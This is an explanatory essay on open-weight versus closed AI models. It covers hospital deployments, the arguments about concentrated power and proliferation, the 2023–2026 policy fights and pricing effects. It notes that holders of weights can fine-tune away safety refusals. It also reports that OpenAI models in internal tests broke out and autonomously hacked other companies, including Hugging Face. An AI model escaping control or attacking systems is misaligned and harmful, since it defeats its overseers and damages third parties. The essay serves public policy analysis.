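# Decentralizing AI: Checking Corporate Power Versus Spreading Dangerous Capabilities

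## What is the dispute over decentralizing AI?

Decentralizing AI means spreading advanced artificial intelligence, or control over it, beyond the few companies that build the most capable systems. Supporters want developers to publish models for anyone to download, and some also want governments to own computers and models for public use. They fear that otherwise a handful of firms will decide who may use a technology that much of work and public life is coming to depend on. Critics of wide release worry that criminals and hostile states will also get published models, and that nobody will then be able to monitor them or cut them off.

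The dispute is mostly about language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, and has become more pressing as downloadable models catch up with commercial ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how many days downloadable models took to match the earlier scores of frontier models, the most capable of their time. On December 3, 2026, the lag was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo.

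### Weights, training and compute

A language model is a long calculation that takes in text and works out, fragment by fragment, what text should follow. The *weights* are the numbers in that calculation, from a few billion in a small model to trillions in the largest. Computers, not programmers, set the weights through *training*. They run the model over huge amounts of text, measure how badly it predicts each next fragment, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. Later rounds of training teach the model to follow instructions and to refuse some requests. The result is a file, and anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model.

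*Compute* means the chips and data centers used to train and run AI models. Training is the main barrier to producing a leading model. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with advisers from over 30 countries, puts the cost of developing one at hundreds of millions of dollars. Running a finished model costs far less, so a published model file is valuable to people who could never have produced it.

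*Fine-tuning* is further training that starts from a model's finished weights and uses a much smaller set of examples. A hospital might fine-tune a model on a few thousand old discharge letters so that it writes in the hospital's style. Fine-tuning on other examples can remove the refusals that the developer trained into the model. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, attributes both the main benefits and the main risks of published models to the fact that anyone can inspect and alter the weights.

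### What a hospital can do with each kind of model

Suppose a hospital wants a model to draft letters and summarize patient files. It can pay for a *closed model*, whose developer keeps the weights and offers access only through its own service. It can download an *open-weight model*. Or it can look for *open-source AI*, which includes the weights, the training code, and a description of the training data.

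| | Closed model | Open-weight model | Open-source AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where patient data goes | To the vendor's servers | Nowhere, if the hospital runs the model itself | Nowhere, if the hospital runs the model itself |
| Changing how the model behaves | Only as far as the vendor permits | By fine-tuning, within the license | By fine-tuning, or by rebuilding with different data |
| Finding out how it came about | What the vendor chooses to disclose | What the developer chooses to disclose | Full code and a detailed account of the data |
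| Losing access | The vendor can alter, retire or cut off the model | The hospital keeps its copy | The hospital keeps its copy |
| Who can watch for misuse | The vendor | Whoever runs the copy | Whoever runs the copy |

University Medicine Magdeburg, a German university hospital, chose to download a version of Meta's Llama with 90 billion weights, which it runs on one server with a single Nvidia H100 chip. *Implementation and User Evaluation of an On-Premise Large Language Model* (Grünig, Kriebel and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system opened to staff in March 2025 and had 322 registered users. Of the 91 who completed a survey, 40 said it saved them at least half an hour a week, and 12 complained of invented answers. A million *tokens* (words or pieces of words) cost about €150, compared with €10 to €15 from a public cloud service, largely because the one chip produces only 25 tokens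 a second. Grünig and colleagues think hospitals may accept the higher price in return for control of their data and independence from outside providers.

Local deployment compares better on cost when the models are small. *Local Deployment of Open-Weight Language Models in Dermatology* (Nahm, Yin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a workstation costing $2,000 to $3,500 can run models of 14 to 33 billion weights, and that a practice with four doctors would spend about as much on two years of cloud subscriptions. The paper concedes that a contract with a vendor can satisfy US privacy law. Its stronger objection is that clinics become dependent on vendors, who change their models and retire old versions within months, so a clinic that has validated a tool on one version must validate it again. Governments can also interrupt a service. Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026)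 describes a US Commerce Department export-control order that forced Anthropic to take two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, fully offline, but could not have shut down the local server in Magdeburg.

A hospital can have a model's weights and still lack the hardware to run it. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, an open-weight model of July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, about thirty times as many as the Magdeburg model. Northflank, a company that rents out computing infrastructure, reports that Moonshot recommends clusters of 64 or more chips for it. A hospital without such a cluster would have to rent capacity from a hosting company, so it would again partly depend on a supplier, though one it could replace. The closed service may also be better at the job. In *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection*, a study of radiology reports, the closed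 GPT-5.3 Chat outperformed the open-weight models tested.

Most of what journalists and researchers call "open source" AI is only open-weight. Under version 1.0 of the Open Source Initiative's Open Source AI Definition, people must be free to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, and to study, modify and share it. The developer must supply the weights, the complete code, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. If the developer cannot share some of the data, a complete description of it is enough.

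Kimi K3 fails to meet the definition on both data and license. NVIDIA, which also offers the model, lists the size of the training data and how Moonshot collected it as undisclosed. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* license lets a hospital use the model internally for free, but a company that sells access to models and takes in more than $20 million over twelve months must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that supplied the data information the definition requires. Exceptions include a national model that a Swiss public consortium trained on public supercomputers and released with its weights, data and training code.

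A hospital is unlikely to retrain such a model itself, so it would benefit from full openness indirectly, through the work of outside researchers. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) write in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that researchers need the training data, as well as the weights, to trace where a model's biases come from and to check whether it scored well on a test because it had been trained on the questions.

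### Use, building and governance

"Decentralizing" AI covers several aims that people often confuse. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes wider use of AI, wider participation in building it, wider sharing of its profits, and a wider say in its governance, meaning the decisions about who may develop, use and share it, and how. Sharing profits is mostly a matter for taxes and donations. Progress on one of these aims can leave the others unchanged or set them back.

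Giving every hospital a free chatbot would let more people use AI, but the vendor would still design the model and write its rules. Publishing a model's weights lets hospitals, universities and small firms build their own versions of it, but one company normally decides whether to publish. Seger and colleagues give the example of Stability AI, whose chief executive justified releasing an image generator by warning against a "centralised, unelected entity" in control of powerful technology. His company made the decision to release it, and he did not explain who should make such decisions.

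The public can also gain more say over AI while fewer people have access to it. Seger and colleagues give the example of AI tools for drug discovery, which have little use outside pharmaceutical research but can be misused to find new toxins. If a legislature or a citizens' assembly chose to restrict such a tool to licensed laboratories, the resulting medicines could still reach everyone. Seger and colleagues conclude that democratic governance should come first, and that wider use and development of AI are good when the people affected want them. This is persuasive within one democracy but weaker across borders, because a restriction that American voters approve also binds hospitals in countries that had no vote. Seger and colleagues acknowledge that existing democratic institutions only work for decisions that stay inside democratic societies.

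Building and governing overlap when people can modify a model. Kapoor and colleagues observe that the developer of a closed model alone decides what behavior is acceptable, whereas anyone who can modify a model can set a different rule. A hospital with its own copy, for example, can decide how frankly the model discusses lethal drug doses. But each holder has authority only over their own copy, with no joint say over which models exist. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of an online forum for people who run models on their own machines, found a similar pattern. Its subjects gained a stable tool and control over their data, and the study describes open models more as "tools for autonomy under constraint" than as vehicles of democracy.

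### The two arguments, premise by premise

Advocates of wide release worry about concentration of power, in which a few companies or governments control advanced AI and whatever depends on it. They argue that this subjects people to what political philosophers call domination, which means living under a power that someone else can use at will, even if they never abuse it.

1. Only a few companies can afford to train frontier models.
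2. While those companies keep the weights, they alone decide who may use the models, at what price and for what.
3. As people come to depend on the models, that control becomes domination.
4. Publishing the weights breaks the control, because anyone can then run and alter a copy. *(Disputed.)*
5. The harm that publishing adds is smaller than the domination it prevents. *(Disputed.)*

Therefore developers should publish their weights, and governments should let them.

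The case for restraint starts from proliferation, the spread of a dangerous capability to people whom nobody can monitor or deter.

1. Nobody can recall weights once they are public.
2. Whoever holds them can strip out the safeguards, such as trained refusals and filters, and run the model unobserved.
3. Some holders will want to do serious harm.
4. Some models, now or soon, will give those people dangerous help that they could not get elsewhere. *(Disputed.)*
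5. Keeping the weights closed would actually deny them that help. *(Disputed.)*
6. The harm this prevents is greater than the cost of leaving power concentrated. *(Disputed.)*

Therefore, developers should withhold the weights of models above some level of capability, and governments may have to require them to. In a variant of this argument, the danger comes from misalignment instead of malice, because a system could pursue aims nobody intended while running on machines nobody can find and switch off.

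Each side largely accepts the other's early premises. Kapoor and colleagues, who see large benefits in openness, list five properties that set open models apart, two of which are that developers cannot withdraw a model or monitor its use. In 2023, for example, Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but a week later they were circulating on a file-sharing network. Bengio and colleagues add that hosting sites can take a model down, which stops many casual wrongdoers but not a determined one. Few opponents of open release deny that a small group of companies controls the most advanced models or that this is a problem.

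The premise that publishing models breaks the companies' control is much less certain. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (2026) cites scholars who argue that even the most open models give people no meaningful part in AI while a few firms own the capacity to train and run them. These scholars want more decentralization. James Landay, a director of Stanford HAI, likewise says that if "open" means only "downloadable", the result is the "same concentration of power, different flag". The Magdeburg hospital's experience supports a modest version of the premise. The hospital escaped its vendors' prices and policies but still depends on Meta or another developer for the next model.

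The disagreement about dangerous help concerns marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. The premise that withholding weights denies people this help gets less attention but matters as much. It fails if thieves can steal the weights or if another developer soon publishes an equal model. Mozilla puts the lag between closed and open models at about four months, close to Raschka's figure for the best open one. At that pace, a company that withholds its weights on its own gives the world about four months to prepare, which could be valuable for patching software but is very little time for most other defenses. The case for withholding weights therefore depends on nearly every developer able to build such a model doing the same, in China as well as the United States.

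Each side also warns of a loss that can't be reversed. Advocates of restraint say that waiting keeps options open, since a developer can still publish later but can't take back what it has published. Advocates of release answer that concentrated power also becomes harder to undo. Landay notes that the longer customers stay with a closed service, the more of their data and history it accumulates, and the harder it is for them to leave. If he is right, the harm from waiting grows over time, and withholding is less reversible than it first appears.

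A person can consistently worry about both corporate control of AI and the spread of dangerous capabilities. David Evan Harris, whom CSET quotes among the opponents of release, says it is important that "no single entity acts as a gatekeeper" to AI, but also that unsecured models pose an enormous risk that nobody can yet contain. These concerns conflict only when applied to the same model at the same time. Someone who holds both can favor releasing weaker models and withholding stronger ones, or look for ways to share governance of AI without releasing the weights. But a general-purpose model's useful and dangerous abilities are in the same weights, so the model that drafts the best hospital discharge letters may also be the one that gives a poisoner the most help.

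## Who has argued for and against open weights since 2023?

The arguments for and against open weights took their current form in 2023, when governments were considering rules for developing powerful models as well as for using them. Advocates of openness accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of wanting rules that would protect them from competition from free models. By the end of July 2026, OpenAI and Google had signed a letter defending open weights, and advocates were directing the accusation mainly at Anthropic.

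### The quarrel over licensing, 2023

In May 2023, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023) answered warnings about human extinction by arguing that the greatest risks come from the people who control a technology. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of fast.ai, which teaches machine learning, developed the point that July in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023). He was replying to the white paper *Frontier AI Regulation*, many of whose authors had ties to OpenAI and Google. The paper proposed safety standards for the most capable models and licenses for companies that wanted to build them.

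Howard argued that nobody can make a general-purpose tool safe against every misuse, just as nobody can build a computer that is useless for blackmail. A regulator who insists on safe models will therefore deny the public access to the models themselves and allow only restricted services such as ChatGPT. The developer's employees would still have the full model, which is far more powerful. If AI becomes as powerful as the white paper warned, everyone who wants power will try to get a full model by theft, by bribery, or by spending the roughly $100 million he thought it cost to train one. The best AI would end up with the richest and least scrupulous people. The licensing board that decides who may build such systems might become the most powerful body in the world.

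He wanted governments to regulate uses instead. People who cause harm with AI would be liable for it, companies would have to disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure, and governments would secure dangerous equipment such as benchtop DNA printers. He also thought that defenders would greatly outnumber attackers if everyone had the full models, because most people are not malicious.

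Howard correctly predicted that organizations shut out of the leading models would train their own, as Moonshot and other Chinese companies have done. He was less convincing when he argued that developing a model can't be harmful because a model does nothing until somebody uses it. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in its internal tests, one of them unreleased, had broken out and hacked other companies. A law that covered only finished products would not have applied to those tests.

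Elizabeth Seger, also the lead author of *Democratising AI*, led the group that made the fullest case for restraint the same year. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) conceded that openness had done much more good than harm in most software and in AI up to then, and thought that the models of 2023 had arguably not reached the level at which the most extreme harms become possible. They were concerned about models they expected soon.

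Publishing the code of ordinary software tends to help defenders, because many people look for bugs and a bug usually has a fix. Seger and colleagues gave four reasons to expect the opposite with highly capable models:

- Anyone holding the weights can disable the safeguards, and can fine-tune the model to add dangerous skills.
- Attackers who can study the weights learn of weaknesses that they would not easily have found otherwise.
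- Researchers need a lot of time and money to investigate a model's flaws, and often find no straightforward repair.
- When a developer does have a repair, it can't make other people install it, and a malicious user has every reason not to.

They recommended releasing models in stages, giving researchers and auditors special access, and involving the public in decisions about AI. They wanted developers to withhold the riskiest models "at least initially", since a model that is too dangerous today may be safe to publish once society has better defenses. These proposals would preserve many of the benefits of openness, but under staged release and special access someone still decides who can use a model, and Howard objected to that power.

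On October 29, 2023, Yann LeCun accused Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic of "massive corporate lobbying" in a post that DailyAI reproduced. LeCun had shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on neural networks, the technology behind today's AI. He was then chief AI scientist at Meta, which had published the weights of its Llama 2 model that July. He wrote that the three men wanted regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves, and that scientists who warned of catastrophe were giving them ammunition. If regulation killed open-source AI, he argued, a few companies on the American West Coast and in China would control people's "entire digital diet". Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research team Google Brain, made a similar charge. Business Insider quotes him as saying that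 some large companies would rather not compete with open source and so were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction".

Hinton, who had left Google that spring, replied by mockingly suggesting the same for nuclear weapons, according to Benzinga's *'Let's Open Source Nuclear Weapons Too'*. Balakrishnan and McIntyre's *AI can't be slowed down, Hinton says* reports that on another occasion he called for a ban on open-source models and compared publishing big ones to selling nuclear weapons at Radio Shack, an American chain of electronics shops. The comparison illustrates that nobody can take back a release. But it assumes the answer to the harder question of marginal risk, because a bomb is already a weapon, while a person with a model's advice still has to obtain materials and make them work.

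Bengio's warnings at the time were more about advanced AI in general than about published weights. VentureBeat reported that the risks were keeping him up at night, and described a paper he co-wrote with Hinton that urged companies and governments to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. That proposal is hard to reconcile with the idea that the two were serving the companies' interests, since the companies would have had to pay. But LeCun's argument doesn't depend on their being insincere, because lobbyists can use an honest warning.

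LeCun, Ng and more than 1,800 other people signed Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* that autumn. They accepted that people can abuse open models, but said the same of proprietary ones and argued that public scrutiny makes technology safer. They also warned that rushing into the wrong regulation could concentrate power.

The signatories are politically very mixed. They include digital ministers from France and Taiwan, the Nobel Peace laureate Maria Ressa, two founders of the French AI company Mistral, and Anjney Midha of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Amba Kak of AI Now, an institute that campaigns against the power of technology companies, also signed, although her colleague Sarah Myers West had just co-written a paper on how companies exploit the word "open". *Open (For Business)* (Widder, Whittaker and West, 2023) found that the word was often closer to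 marketing than to a technical description. The signatories could agree partly because they did not specify which models anyone should publish. They said openly that they had different views on how to manage and release open-source AI.

### Meta, DeepSeek and Washington, 2024 and 2025

In early 2024 the US Commerce Department asked for comments on models with published weights. Mozilla and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, organized a joint letter in response. The letter urged the White House and Congress to "exercise great caution" about regulating the publication of open models (Mozilla, 2024). Mozilla, which has spent decades building an open-source web browser, gave competition, accountability and independent security research as its own reasons.

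Other veterans of the open internet disagreed, including Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who co-founded Creative Commons. The organization writes licenses for sharing creative work freely, and its chief executive had signed the 2023 statement. Lessig, who was then representing OpenAI whistleblowers, told Transformer in *Lawrence Lessig is very worried about freely available AI model weights* that current models were unlikely to pose a significant risk but future ones might. He dismissed the analogy with open-source software as "obviously fallacious".

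Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, became the most prominent business advocate of open weights. In a July 2024 essay, he wrote that Meta, unlike OpenAI, did not make money by selling access to models, so it lost little by giving them away. He also did not want Meta to depend on a rival's AI the way its apps depend on Apple's phones. On safety, he argued that if AI is widely available, large institutions with more computing power can hold off small groups of wrongdoers. This argument works best for attacks that defenders can counter with more computing power, and much less well for biological weapons.

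Zuckerberg called Llama "open source", but Lawfare pointed out that the license for Llama 3.2 did not meet the accepted definition in several respects and that Meta had kept the training data private. Meta has since kept its most capable models closed, but Zuckerberg still makes the political argument for open weights. In July 2026 he wrote in *The Wall Street Journal* against the idea that the only safe path for AI is an "extreme concentration of power", as the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* recounts.

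In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that reasons step by step and came close to OpenAI's best public model in mathematics and programming. Until then, Americans could treat open weights as a matter for American companies and their regulators, but now they had to ask what withholding weights in the United States would achieve if Chinese companies kept publishing theirs.

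Those companies had practical reasons to publish. US export controls limited their supply of advanced chips, and according to DW the companies concentrated on dozens of open models built on "good enough" technology. Zixuan Li, a product director at the Chinese developer Z.ai, said in an interview quoted by Uren (2026) in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that his company wanted to contribute to research and needed to be open "for people to use our models" abroad. A foreign bank or ministry that hesitates to send data to a server in China may be willing to run a Chinese model on its own machines.

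The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 promised to support open-source and open-weight models, partly so that the world would build on American ones, and let developers decide whether to publish. Privately, some officials were trying to keep Chinese models out. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that in 2025 the Commerce Department considered putting Chinese AI developers on its Entity List, which would have cut off American users who lacked a license. That year, security agencies also considered a public warning, and the White House considered an order making American hosts of Chinese models liable for security breaches. Colleagues who feared that regulation would stifle innovation stopped all of these plans. Some of those colleagues, including the adviser Sriram Krishnan, had left by the summer of 2026.

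### Kimi K3 and the July letters, 2026

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and promised to publish the weights on July 27. The model ranked near the top of several public leaderboards and cost much less to use than its American rivals, although a joint British and American government evaluation placed it well below other frontier models at cyberattacks. The day after the announcement, at a conference in Shanghai, President Xi Jinping called for global cooperation on AI and criticized countries that stretch national security too far. Lichtenberg (2026) observes in *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post* that Xi was using the same language of openness that American companies would soon use.

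Officials in Washington revived their earlier plans. The White House chief of staff and the secretaries of the Treasury and Commerce discussed sanctions, a trade blacklist, and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers, according to *New York Times* reporting summarized by The Decoder. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, publicly took the opposite side. He wrote that the leading closed developers were "already a duopoly" in revenue and wanted the government to eliminate their open-source competitors. An unnamed source told Axios that every three to five months, leading labs or their allies had brought the administration a proposal to ban open models. The source did not identify the labs, so this is weak evidence against any particular company.

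The administration then found a position that most of its members could share. In the week of July 20, Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of large-scale covert distillation, or secretly training its model on the outputs of an American one. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) identifies the American model as Anthropic's Fable. Kratsios also praised ordinary distillation as vital to open innovation. Officials could now threaten Moonshot with sanctions for theft while continuing to support open weights. But even Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at rival OpenAI, wrote that distillation could not account for K3's performance.

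American companies that relied on open models still expected restrictions. On July 24, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, used his first post on X to publish the company's open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), with 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Dell, Palantir, Mistral, Hugging Face, Mozilla, the Linux Foundation and Andreessen Horowitz. The letter does not mention China. The signatories argued that open weights let startups, universities and public institutions use advanced AI without paying frontier prices for every task. They also expected open weights to increase competition among providers and let customers keep control of their data and switch suppliers. They asked the government to widen access to compute, pay for shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They wanted targeted legal remedies for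 unlawful copying through distillation, but no broad limits on the technique.

The signatories acknowledged that developers cannot control weights after releasing them, but argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' models and that a few closed systems create "single points of failure". They had a recent example in an autonomous cyberattack on Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing models. Hugging Face reported the attack on July 16, and OpenAI admitted days later that its own models had carried it out. When Hugging Face tried to analyze the intrusion, the safeguards on closed frontier models blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then ran Z.ai's open-weight GLM 5.2 on its own hardware and analyzed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours. Uren sees this as a reason not to ban foreign open models,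 but he also expects that open-weight models will soon be capable of the same kind of attack and that nobody will be able to keep their safeguards in place.

Most of the signatories also had a commercial interest. Yoav Artzi, a computer scientist at Cornell who also works for Google DeepMind, examined those interests that week in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (Artzi, 2026). He argues that Nvidia gains when many organizations train and run models and none grows strong enough to design its own chips. Hugging Face's business depends on people sharing models. Artzi admits that academics like himself need open models for their research. He finds OpenAI's and Anthropic's opposition just as easy to explain, since free alternatives threaten their valuations. These interests don't settle who is right, and Artzi thinks that the concerns about security and concentrated power both have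 substance.

Google and OpenAI did not sign at first but did so over the following weekend. By August 3 the letter had more than 270 signatories, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They included Amazon and SpaceX, as well as many companies that mostly buy AI rather than build it, such as Uber, DoorDash, Spotify and Comcast. The letter does not commit signatories to publishing anything, so Google and OpenAI could support it and keep their best models closed.

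Anthropic did not sign. Amodei, its chief executive, replied on July 27 that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that a ban would address neither of his two fears. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for conquest or repression. It could do so whether or not it published its models, and the most dangerous one might be a secret model for the Chinese army. His second fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will be misaligned. He thinks open weights may add to this danger, but that forbidding American businesses to use them would not help, since the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

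Amodei asked for three measures instead:

- The United States should stop selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and should act against smuggling.
- The government should deter distillation on an industrial scale, which lets Chinese developers achieve more than their chips would otherwise allow.
- Every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, should have to pass safety tests before release. Weaker models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt.

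He agreed with the letter on access, competition and customer control, but disagreed that wide access necessarily favors defenders. A capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, he wrote, while producing and distributing a vaccine would take years even in the best case.

Sacks and other critics saw Anthropic as defending its business. Amodei's denial is consistent with his proposal, but the proposal would burden open models more than closed ones. Developers couldn't release a model that failed a mandatory test. A closed developer can often pass by adding filters and monitoring, which the publisher of open weights cannot enforce. Strict testing could therefore keep the most capable open models from being released, even without a formal ban on open weights. Amodei would answer that a model's release should depend on what the tests find, and he mentions research on training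 methods that could make open weights safer. Whether or not his first two measures are good policy, they would also slow Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* also favors tests over a ban. It proposes that any model, wherever it comes from, be required to pass tests for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks before it can be sold in the United States.

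A third document, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared on July 28. It is a short statement by employees of frontier AI companies, who warn that their industry may be close to automating AI research and that progress could then outrun human control. They argue that no company or country can risk slowing down alone, and that the tools for slowing down together don't exist. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They do not ask anyone to slow down now, and they do not mention open weights.

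The number of signatures rose from 1,134 on the first day to 1,324 by August 2 (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). A saved copy of the first day's list shows 533 signers from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed. The signers make up about 10 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's, according to a tally that thezvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

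The signers wanted different things. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, thought the world might soon need a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. A colleague who also signed opposed any halt and hoped for a future with many AI systems in balance. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, complained that the statement played down the danger. Other critics saw it as a first step toward international tyranny.

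The push for restrictions lost force, at least for a time. The Decoder reports that the administration backed off after the industry protested. In August, the White House completed a voluntary framework for reviewing new models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework includes a clause that nothing in it restricts open models after their release.

### Alliances across party and business lines

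The dispute does not divide left from right. Sacks and the officials who wanted to blacklist Chinese developers advised the same Republican president. Mozilla and Lessig disagree, though both come from the movement for a free internet. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced a bill against Chinese distillation. Distrust of the large AI companies also crosses party lines. Humans First, a conservative group that opposes concentrating power in AI companies, organized the 142 protests against data centers on July 18.

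Business models explain more of these positions, but not all of them. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all earn money from closed models, yet only Anthropic refused to sign the open-weights letter. Meta signed it while keeping its own best models closed. OpenAI signed the letter too, but it also endorsed "Pacing the Frontier" as a company. The attack on Hugging Face had shaken Altman, who said afterward that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

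Just over half of the people who signed the pacing statement on its first day worked for OpenAI, Google or Meta, all of which had signed the open-weights letter. A few came from other signatories of the letter, including Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and EleutherAI, a nonprofit that publishes open models. The overlap shows that many people at these organizations saw no reason to choose between supporting open models and preparing to slow frontier AI development. It doesn't show that the organizations themselves hold both views, because an employee's signature doesn't commit the employer.

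The open-weights letter is mostly about cheap models for everyday work, while the pacing statement is about automated research at the leading companies. The two requests still conflict if open-weight developers stay only a few months behind those companies. The letter's signatories want to keep "the frontier plural", with many organizations able to build advanced models, but an agreement to slow down is easier to reach and to check when there are few. If published models can also do AI research, anyone with enough compute could carry on after the leading companies had stopped. OpenAI appears to have noticed this problem, since it asked for "the open-source community" to help design the tools. Neither document explains how an agreement would bind people who publish or download weights.

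| Who | Position on open weights | Main reason | Own stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Howard, 2023 | For; regulate uses, not development | Licensing would give a few companies too much power | Teaches machine learning |
| LeCun, 2023 | For | A few companies would control what people read and see | Worked for Meta, which published Llama |
| Hinton, since 2023 | Against publishing large models | Anyone could misuse them | Had left Google |
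| Seger and colleagues, 2023 | Withhold the riskiest models, at least at first | Users can strip safeguards, and release is permanent | Mostly policy researchers |
| Zuckerberg, 2024 and 2026 | For, though Meta's best models are now closed | Extreme concentration of power is itself dangerous | Did not rely on selling model access |
| Trump administration, 2025 and 2026 | For; divided over Chinese models | Innovation and American influence | Competition with China |
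| Nvidia, Microsoft and other signatories, 2026 | Against premature restrictions | Competition, customer control and cyber defense | Many sell chips or hosting, or buy cheap models |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Signed the open-weights letter; also wants tools for pacing | AI research may accelerate too fast | Sells closed models |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Against a ban; test all highly capable models | Authoritarian power, cyberattacks and biological weapons | Sells closed models |

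## Do open weights weaken the largest AI companies?

The companies that signed the July 2026 letter expected open weights to increase competition among AI providers. Critics on the left think most of the benefit goes to the companies that own the chips, the data centers and the customer relationships. By late 2026, evidence supported both views. Open-weight models had made routine AI work very cheap and were used for much of it. But the leading companies selling closed models were earning more than ever, and most organizations that ran large open models still depended on a few suppliers of computing power.

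### How a free model limits the price of a closed one

A company that is the only seller of a good AI model can charge each customer almost as much as the model is worth to them. Once somebody publishes the weights of a comparable model, customers can run that one instead, and the seller faces a ceiling:

*highest price a customer will pay = cost of running the open model + value of the closed model's extra quality*

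The cost of running an open model covers hardware or a hosting fee, plus staff to maintain the system. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, explain why this cost tends to be low. Any company can host a published model, so hosts compete and the price falls toward the cost of computing, as in a commodity market.

In an example with invented numbers, an insurer has 100,000 claims a month to process. Clerks would cost $100,000, and hosting an open model would cost $5,000. A closed model gets 2 percent of the claims wrong, and each mistake costs $4 to fix. The open model gets another 0.5 percent of claims wrong for each month of capability lag, the time open models take to catch up with closed ones.

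| Capability lag | Open model's error rate | Monthly cost of its extra errors | Most the insurer will pay for the closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | $0 | $5,000 |
| 4 months | 4% | $8,000 | $13,000 |
| 12 months | 8% | $24,000 | $29,000 |
| No open model exists | n/a | n/a | $92,000 |

If the open model lags by four months, it makes 2,000 more mistakes than the closed one, so the insurer would pay up to $8,000 above the hosting cost to avoid them. With a lag of a year, the most it would pay more than doubles. If there were no open model, the insurer would have to use its clerks instead, so it would pay up to $92,000 for the closed model, on top of the $8,000 it would still spend fixing that model's mistakes. Competition among closed companies would probably keep the real price well below that.

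The lag matters only where customers notice the difference in quality. If last year's open model already sorts the insurer's mail perfectly, the insurer gains nothing from using a better one for that job. But when only the newest closed model can do a job, open models don't limit what its developer can charge. Open weights should therefore lower prices for routine work first and for the hardest work last.

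The insurer can benefit without adopting the open model, as long as its threat to leave is believable. The technology analyst Patience (2026) makes this point in *Patience on AI*, arguing that open models can set prices without winning market share. But the insurer would have to retest its software on a new model, and if that cost the equivalent of $6,000 a month, the ceiling with a four-month lag would rise from $13,000 to $19,000.

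The price ceiling also rises if hosts don't compete freely. Moonshot, for example, can use its license terms for large hosts of Kimi K3 to keep the price above the cost of computing. A license that lets anyone host the model without paying a license fee protects customers better.

### Switching, control and inspection

Open weights can also weaken a supplier's hold on its customers in ways that have little to do with price. In June 2026, the US export-control order took Anthropic's Fable 5 offline for about three weeks. Vercel runs a gateway that passes requests from business software to many competing models, and its customers can change models by editing one line of code. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) reports that Fable 5's daily volume on the gateway returned almost exactly to its old level in July, but nine in ten of the teams using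 it that month had never used it before. The ability to switch seems to have protected customers without much loss of business for Anthropic. Vercel doesn't report how many earlier users moved to open models.

Companies can also adapt an open model to their own work, though few do so yet. In a survey by Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, the share of AI developers who give models further training rose from 6 percent in 2025 to 10 percent in 2026. Of those, 91 percent relied on an outside partner, according to *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026), an account on the Chinese news site 观察者网. The American coding company Cursor, for example, built on a Chinese open model and trained its own version with help from the hosting company Fireworks.

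Running a model locally keeps data private, as the Magdeburg hospital found, but many buyers don't know this. Frank Nagle told Eastwood that companies often fear an open model will make their private data public (*AI open models have benefits. So why aren’t they more widely used?*).

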